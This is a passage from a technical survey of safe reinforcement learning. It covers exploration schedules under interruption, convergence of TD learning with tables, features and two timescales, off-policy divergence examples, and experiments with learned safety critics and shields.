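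The agents must still explore. Let ε_t be the probability of exploring at step t, and θ_t the probability of obeying an interruption. Designers want ε_t to go to zero and θ_t to go to 1. In the worst case, an operator tries to interrupt every step, and a single agent explores freely with probability ε_t(1 − θ_t). El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that exploration can continue forever with

ε_t = c / log t and θ_t = 1 − c′ / log t.

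The probability of free exploration is then cc′/(log t)², whose sum over t is infinite. Reaching a distant state may take many exploratory steps in a row, which adds further powers of log t to the denominator. The sum is still infinite, because every power of log t grows more slowly than t.

Their theorem also lists a schedule based on visit counts, which for a single agent is ε = c/n and θ = 1 − c′/n. This schedule fails in the worst case because the product ε(1 − θ) is cc′/n², which has a finite sum. Replacing n with √n in both formulas fixes the problem, because the product becomes cc′/n, which has an infinite sum.

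With slow decay, the agent also takes longer to become obedient. With c = c′ = 1 and natural logarithms, it still ignores about one interruption in fourteen after a million steps. El Mhamdi and colleagues consider this worst case unlikely in practice and expect faster schedules to be usable. The agent can never ignore the RECREG shield, which corresponds to θ_t = 1 from the start. Only the backup policy can then provide the missing exploration.

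### Tracking a slowly changing policy

The alternative to Q-learning is to keep estimating the current policy and to limit how fast it changes. Walton (2020), in *An Adiabatic Theorem for Policy Tracking with TD-learning*, calculates how slow the changes must be for discounted TD(0) in a table. Suppose that the learning rate at step t is t^−a, the transition probabilities change by about t^−p per step, and the long-run frequency of the rarest state falls as t^−r. The error after T steps is then at most of order

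T^−(p−a−r) + √(log T) · T^−(a−3r)/2.

The first term measures how far the estimates lag behind the policy, and the second measures noise. With a = 0.6 and r = 0, the noise term falls roughly as T^−0.3. If p = 0.7, the lag falls only as T^−0.1, so reducing it tenfold takes ten billion times as many steps. If p is at least 0.9, the policy changes do not worsen the order of the error. Even when p = 0.9, the policy need not converge, because changes of size t^−0.9 have an infinite sum.

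Tracking can get harder as a policy becomes safer, because the policy may visit dangerous states less and less often. With a = 0.6, the bound goes to zero only if r is below 0.2. Walton also treats the sequence of policies as given, whereas most learners use the estimates to choose their next policy.

### Two learning rates

Two-timescale methods allow for this dependence. They update one set of numbers with step sizes α_n and another with smaller step sizes β_n, where

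Σ α_n = Σ β_n = ∞, Σ α_n² < ∞, Σ β_n² < ∞ and β_n/α_n → 0.

For example, α_n = n^−0.6 and β_n = 1/n satisfy all these conditions. After a million updates, β_n is about 250 times smaller than α_n. The numbers updated with α_n therefore behave as if the slower ones were fixed, and the slower ones behave as if the faster ones had already converged. Actor-critic methods, for instance, use a critic that quickly estimates the values of the current policy and an actor that slowly changes the policy.

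Suppose that the risk at B must not exceed 0.2, and that the robot moves fast with probability 1/(1 + y), where y is a penalty for risk. The risk at B is then 0.125 + 0.25/(1 + y). TD(0) estimates it with step size α_n, while the penalty follows

y_{n+1} = max(0, y_n + β_n[S_n(B) − 0.2]).

The penalty y starts at 0, where the robot always moves fast and the risk is 0.375, so the penalty rises. The risk falls to 0.25 at y = 1 and to 0.2 at y = 7/3, where the penalty stops changing. If the penalty changed much faster than the estimate, it would keep rising after the policy had become safe enough, because the estimate would still reflect the earlier policy.

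With β_n = 1/n, the penalty converges very slowly, like the patrol robot's estimate. Near the solution, one more unit of penalty lowers the risk by only about 0.0225, so the error in the penalty shrinks as n^−0.0225. A step size of 100/n fixes this, but it is larger than n^−0.6 for the first 100,000 updates, so the intended separation between the step sizes appears only after that.

Proofs for two-timescale methods must also show that the iterates stay bounded. Borkar's 1997 theorem assumed this, along with independent noise, although the noise in reinforcement learning usually comes from a Markov chain. *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (Mahadevan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves both boundedness and convergence with probability one under Markov noise, without forcing the iterates back into a fixed range. Its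 key lemma bounds the fast iterates by a constant times one plus the largest size the slow iterates have reached so far. Earlier proofs tried to use the slow iterates' current size instead, but that bound is harder to prove.

The theorem assumes that the mean differential equation for the fast numbers has a single stable solution for each setting of the slow ones, and that the slow equation has one too. It also assumes similar conditions when the numbers are very large. Under these assumptions, the fast numbers approach the solution for the current slow numbers, and both converge. Mahadevan and colleagues use the theorem to give the first proof that TDC(λ) converges with probability one with linear features and data from another policy. TDC(λ) is a variant of TD learning that uses a second set of weights to correct its updates.

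The theorem requires the noise to come from a Markov chain with one long-run distribution, which does not change as the learner changes its policy. The penalty example violates this assumption because the robot's current policy generates its data. Using a fixed behaviour policy with importance-sampling ratios would satisfy it. However, the theorem also requires the updates to be Lipschitz, meaning that their sensitivity to the learned numbers is bounded. An update may not meet this requirement if it multiplies a ratio that depends on the penalty by an estimate with no fixed bound.

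## Experiments with neural networks in place of tables

Learning a table of values requires many visits to every state. The simulated hopping robot that Fontanari and colleagues tested has a 12-dimensional continuous state, so it almost never returns to exactly the same state. For such systems, researchers compute the estimates from a smaller set of adjustable weights that all states share. The convergence theorem for per-state learning rates then no longer applies.

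### One update moves many estimates

The simplest method describes each state x by features φ₁(x), …, φ_K(x), such as speed or distance to an obstacle, and estimates its value as

V_w(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + … + w_Kφ_K(x).

TD(0) adds α_t δ_t φ_k(x_t) to each weight w_k, where δ_t is the TD target minus the estimate for x_t. As *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out, this can change the estimates for all states with similar features, whereas an update to a table changes only the estimate for x_t.

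An engineer could still use a local clock, which sets each state's learning rate by the number of visits to that state. In a table, the choice of clock affects only the speed of learning. When states share weights, it also affects how much each state influences those weights. A local clock with a rate of 1/n gives every state equal influence in the long run, which can make the weights diverge. The main convergence theorem for features therefore uses one sequence of learning rates for all states.

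### The limit with linear features

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that the weights converge with probability one if the data come from a single endless run of the policy under evaluation. For a finite chain, they assume that γ < 1, that the chain is aperiodic and can reach every state from every other, and that no feature is a linear combination of the others. The learning rates must meet the Robbins–Monro conditions, never increase, and be fixed in advance.

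The shrinking boxes used for tables don't work here, because the features usually cannot represent the expected TD targets exactly. The average update moves the weights towards the projection of these targets, which is the closest function that the features can represent. Projection can increase the largest error, so Tsitsiklis and Van Roy use a different measure:

‖e‖² = Σ_x d(x) · e(x)²,

where d(x) is the long-run share of steps that the process spends in x. Averaging an error over the next states cannot increase this measure, because the process enters states with the same frequencies d(x). Discounting then multiplies it by γ, and projection cannot increase it either. The combined operation is a contraction, so the weights converge to the one function V* that equals the projection of its own expected targets.

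The same facts bound the error. Let ΠV be the best approximation to the true values V. By Pythagoras's theorem,

‖V − V*‖² = ‖V − ΠV‖² + ‖ΠV − V*‖² ≤ ‖V − ΠV‖² + γ²‖V − V*‖²,

and therefore

‖V − V*‖ ≤ ‖V − ΠV‖ / √(1 − γ²).

*A Finite Sample Analysis of Distributional TD Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) states the bound in this form. The main theorem of 1997 has the weaker factor 1/(1 − γ), and a footnote gives the improved one. With γ = 0.99, the weaker factor is 100 and the improved factor is 7.1.

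This bounds an average error in which rare states count little. If γ = 0.99 and the best approximation has an error of 0.01, the limit can have an error of up to 0.071. The error in a single state x can then be as large as 0.071/√d(x). For a state that accounts for fewer than about one step in 200, this exceeds 1, so the bound doesn't rule out any probability there.

The A–B chain shows how the limit can understate a risk. Suppose that the only feature equals 1 in both states, as if the robot's sensor could not tell them apart. Both estimates are then equal to w. Two thirds of the updates are for A when every episode starts there, so without discounting the average update is zero when

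(2/3)(0.5w − w) + (1/3)(0.2 + 0.4w − w) = 0.

The solution is w = 0.125, which is correct for A but half the true risk at B. The policy would appear to be 0.2-safe, and more data would not reveal the mistake. TD(λ) with λ = 1, which learns from the outcomes of whole runs, would converge to the best approximation, 0.167, which is also too low for B.

Linearly dependent features cause no further error. If two sensors always give the same reading, only the sum of their weights affects the estimates. In *Finite Sample Analysis of Linear Temporal Difference Learning with Arbitrary Features*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2025) credit Wang and Zhang (2024) with proving that the weights still converge with probability one to a set of solutions that all give the same estimates. Xie and colleagues add the first convergence rates for this case, again with one learning rate for all states. But if the features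 cannot distinguish A from B, the estimated risk for B is still wrong.

### Why off-policy data can cause divergence

The proof for linear features depends on using the policy's own state frequencies. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes a system in which other frequencies cause divergence. State 1 always leads to state 2, which leads only to itself. The discount factor γ is 0.99, and all costs are zero, so the true values are zero. The only feature is 1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2. With weight w, the estimates are therefore w and 2w, and w = 0 gives the exact values.

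The TD target is 0.99 · 2w = 1.98w in both states. An update for state 1 changes w by +0.98αw, and an update for state 2 changes it by −0.04αw. Under the policy, the process stays in state 2, so w shrinks to zero. But if half the updates are for state 1, the average change is +0.47αw, and w moves away from zero. This happens whenever more than about 4 per cent of the updates are for state 1.

w diverges even when the learning rates satisfy the Robbins–Monro conditions. With a learning rate of 1/n, it grows roughly as n^0.47, without limit because the rates sum to infinity. The values in a table would converge to zero on the same data.

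Importance-sampling ratios, which correct the targets in a table, do not help either, because there is only one action and the ratio is always 1. Even data from the right policy can cause the problem. For example, if a tester stops every run after two steps, restarts it in state 1 and still uses the estimate for the last state reached, half the updates are for state 1. The example also works without discounting, because a 1 per cent chance of reaching a goal at each step gives the same average updates with γ = 1.

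Tsitsiklis and Van Roy prove more generally that, for any γ strictly between 0 and 1 and any fixed sampling distribution over at least two states, some chain and feature make the expected error of the weight grow without limit.

With linear function approximation, TD(0) converges on some off-policy data. In *Convergence of off-policy TD(0) with linear function approximation for reversible Markov chains*, Overmars, Goseling and Boucherie (2025) consider the ratio of each transition's probability to that of its reverse. They show that if this ratio differs between the behaviour and target policies by at most a factor of c, the weights converge with probability one for γ < 2/(c + 1). With γ = 0.99, c must be below about 1.02, so the ratios can differ by only about 2 per cent. The theorem also requires every transition to have a possible reverse, so it does not apply to tasks in which a fall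 ends the run.

Neural networks are nonlinear functions of their weights, so the linear theorem does not apply to them even with on-policy data. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy give a three-state example where all costs are zero and the representable value tables form a spiral around the correct one. The expected TD targets are closer to zero than the current table but rotated, and the point on the spiral nearest to them is farther from zero than the current table, so the estimates diverge. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy call the example "somewhat contrived" and leave open whether neural networks can diverge in this way.

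Many implementations add a target network, a slowly changing copy of the network that supplies the estimate for the next state. *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods* (Fellows, Smith and Whiteson, 2023) proves that a target network can guarantee convergence even for nonlinear networks and off-policy data, under certain regularity conditions and with a well-tuned update frequency. A target network alone does not guarantee convergence. In the two-state example with equal shares of updates, fitting w fully to targets from a frozen weight w̄ gives w = 1.188w̄, so the weight grows by 19 per cent each time the copy is refreshed.

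### Earlier safety critics

Srinivasan and colleagues used a neural safety critic in SQRL in 2020, and later work found that such critics often underestimate costs. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared the cost estimates of two established methods with averages over 1,000 episodes and found that the estimates were consistently too low during training. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) also found significant underestimation with off-policy data, which led to violations of the cost limit.

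Gao and colleagues attribute the bias to the search for low costs. Suppose two actions each have a true risk of 0.25, and each estimate is independently 0.1 too high or too low with equal probability. The lower estimate is then 0.20 on average, so a policy that prefers low estimates tends to choose actions whose risk the critic underestimates. To offset this, their method stores unsafe states and adds a cost to states that resemble them.

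In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) had already trained a critic to overestimate risk. Training raises the critic's estimates for actions the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions in the stored data. The two effects cancel if the policy chooses actions with the same frequencies as the data, so the added caution depends on how much the policy's choices differ from the data. In practice, the agent draws 100 actions and takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. If all 100 were equally risky and the estimates had independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, the chosen estimate would be about 0.125 too low on average. The deliberate overestimate must exceed this bias for the chosen estimate to overstate the risk on average.

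In simulated navigation, manipulation and walking tasks, the method reduced failure rates by up to 50 per cent compared with earlier methods. Even with a failure threshold of zero, the agents failed quite a few times early in training, which Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute mainly to errors in the network. They also prove a bound on the failure probability after each policy update, but one of its terms is proportional to 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 when γ = 0.99. The bound is therefore informative only if each update changes the policy very little or the built-in overestimate is large.

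Later papers build caution into the critic in other ways. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains four critics and uses the most pessimistic estimate, a choice it describes as a heuristic. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) stores safe and unsafe transitions separately so that training still includes failures once they become rare. Unless the training objective corrects for it, oversampling failures inflates the estimated risk, just as a larger learning rate for failures does.

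Zhang and Guo instead try to avoid overstating future costs by adding a penalty of λ times the squared estimate. In a table, each estimate would then equal its target divided by 1 + λ, which is 9 per cent below the target when λ = 0.1. The targets contain later estimates, so the reduction compounds from step to step like an extra discount factor.

### Estimating the probability of success

Fontanari and colleagues evaluate a fixed policy, so their targets do not have the bias that comes from choosing the lowest estimate. After a step from x to x′, their target for V(x) is

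- 0 if x violates a constraint,
- 1 if x is in the target set,
- V(x′) otherwise.

They assume that every run eventually ends in one of the first two cases, so the undiscounted equation for V has only one bounded solution. They do not prove that training a network leads to this solution.

The network has five layers, with 256 units per hidden layer and a linear output, so its estimates can lie outside the range from 0 to 1. The target network moves about 0.1 per cent of the way towards the main network at each step. Training stops when the weights barely change, which can happen before convergence if progress is slow. Runs start in random states and end at a time limit, but the targets still use the estimate for the last state. The state frequencies in the data can therefore differ from those the linear theorem requires, as in the two-step runs above.

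The evidence for accuracy therefore comes from measurements. For each of 1,000 test states per system, Fontanari and colleagues ran the policy 4,000 times and calculated a 99.5 per cent confidence interval for its success probability. They counted a state as successful if its whole interval was at or above the required probability of 0.99 (at most 22 failures), and as unsuccessful if the whole interval was below it (at least 58 failures). They excluded the states in between, less than 4.5 per cent of the total.

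The comparison method was again worst-case reachability, in a version called Lipschitz Continuous Reachability Learning (LCRL). Both methods evaluated the same policies, with three random seeds per system. In a race between two simulated drones, the probabilistic network accepted fewer unsuccessful states at the standard thresholds. LCRL could match it only with a stricter threshold, which raised its false-alarm rate above 6 per cent.

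The Hopper, a one-legged robot, had to reach the 50-metre mark without falling while random disturbances changed its velocity. LCRL's median rate of missed failures was about 4 per cent higher than the network's, though their best runs were nearly equal. The network had almost no false alarms. A correct worst-case method would never accept a state that often fails under disturbances within the known bound, so LCRL's missed failures must be learning errors. Fontanari and colleagues suggest that the disturbances it learned were not the worst possible. However, the network needed about eight and a half hours of computation for the Hopper, compared with six minutes for LCRL.

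These tests show how often the estimates fall on the correct side of 0.99, but not whether runs from states with an estimate of 0.7 succeed 70 per cent of the time. *EigenSafe* (2025) criticises learned safety critics because their outputs often do not match the actual probability of staying safe.

Fontanari and colleagues also used the network as a shield for a faster policy trained without disturbances. A more cautious backup policy takes over when the average predicted success probability at the next state falls below 0.99. The table gives the number of successes in 100 runs, averaged over 11 seeds.

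| Largest disturbance | With shield | Without shield |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 m/s | 99.1 | 97.1 |
| 0.15 m/s, as in training | 97.2 | 90.8 |
| 0.20 m/s | 91.0 | 83.1 |

At the training level, 2.8 per cent of shielded runs failed, although the threshold was set at 1 per cent. Fontanari and colleagues think this is because the faster policy visits states unlike those in the training data. But even exact estimates would not guarantee that 99 per cent of runs succeed, because the shield checks each step separately. If every step had a 0.5 per cent chance of an immediate fall and was otherwise safe, every step would pass the check, but 39 per cent of 100-step runs would fail.

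### Estimating the safety of an option

Ascari and colleagues estimate the safety of a whole option, such as driving to the next intersection. If p_t is the probability, from their logic program, that the action at step t is safe, and the option takes T steps, its safety from state s is

S(s) = E[p₀ · p₁ · … · p_{T−1}].

If three steps each have a safety of 0.9, the product is 0.729. This is the probability that all three are safe if, for a given path, the steps' safety is independent. Unlike SQRL's definition, this one doesn't require the run to end when an unsafe event occurs.

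Let β(s′) be the probability that the option ends on reaching s′, and p(s, a) the safety of action a in state s. Splitting off the first step gives

S(s) = E[p(s, a) · (β(s′) + (1 − β(s′)) · S(s′))].

The continuation probability 1 − β(s′) multiplies the value of the next state, so it acts as a state-dependent discount factor. It does not bias the estimate, because the quantity being estimated excludes steps after the option ends.

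Ascari and colleagues prove that if every option ends within N steps, this equation has exactly one solution between 0 and 1. Repeated substitution reaches it in at most N rounds, because after k rounds the starting values affect only options still running after k steps, and no option runs longer than N steps.

The theorem assumes exact averages over the next states, so it does not show that TD updates from samples converge. Tsitsiklis's theorem could show this for a table, but the learning rates in these experiments do not meet its conditions. No comparable theorem covers the neural critic. The solution does not depend on how the agent chooses between options, so a changing policy is less of a problem for a table. With a network, a changing policy still alters the mix of training states, and therefore how the network balances its errors across them.

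The shield multiplies the probability of choosing each option by its estimated safety and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the agent is equally likely to choose two options with safeties of 0.9 and 0.1, the shield changes the probabilities of choosing them to 0.9 and 0.1. The overall probability of safety rises from 0.5 to 0.82, but the agent can still choose the dangerous option.

The experiments used two simulated city maps, with ten seeds and 500,000 steps per run. On the large map, the agent had to avoid a military zone and, during school hours, pedestrians. On the smaller map, it sometimes had to repeat its previous action. The table shows how much the neural critic reduced violations relative to other methods.

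| Map | Comparison method | Critic trained in advance | Critic trained during use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Options without a safety mechanism | Almost no violations | 87% fewer |
| Large | Options with a learned penalty for violations | Almost no violations | 83% fewer |
| Small | Options with a learned penalty for violations | 99% fewer | 80% fewer |
| Small | Options with a fixed penalty for violations | 99% fewer | 79% fewer |
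| Small | Shield that checks one action at a time | 98% fewer | 75% fewer |

Only the two comparison methods used for the large map consistently reached the goal there. In tuning runs, the version with a learned penalty had about 770 violations, so an 83 per cent reduction would still leave about 130. Training in advance gives better results but requires a separate data collection phase.

Ascari and colleagues also compared the neural critic with a table. For the small map, the table has 4,232 entries, one for each combination of position, school hours and option, while the network has 260 parameters. Training during use on this map took 138 seconds per 100,000 steps with the table and 193 with the network. On the large map, the times were 143 and 156 seconds.

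The evidence that both critics are accurate is a set of heat maps in which the areas marked as unsafe match the known dangers. Unlike Fontanari and colleagues, Ascari and colleagues do not compare the estimates with exact or sampled probabilities. The lower number of violations shows that the estimates help in choosing options, but not that an estimate of 0.9 means a 90 per cent chance of safety.

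On the small map, even the table merges different states. The risk of starting to drive left depends on the previous action, because the car may repeat it, but neither critic receives this action as an input. The table therefore averages over the possible previous actions, weighted by how often each occurs, and these frequencies change with the agent's policy. The fixed-point theorem applies to the full state, including the previous action, not to these merged entries.
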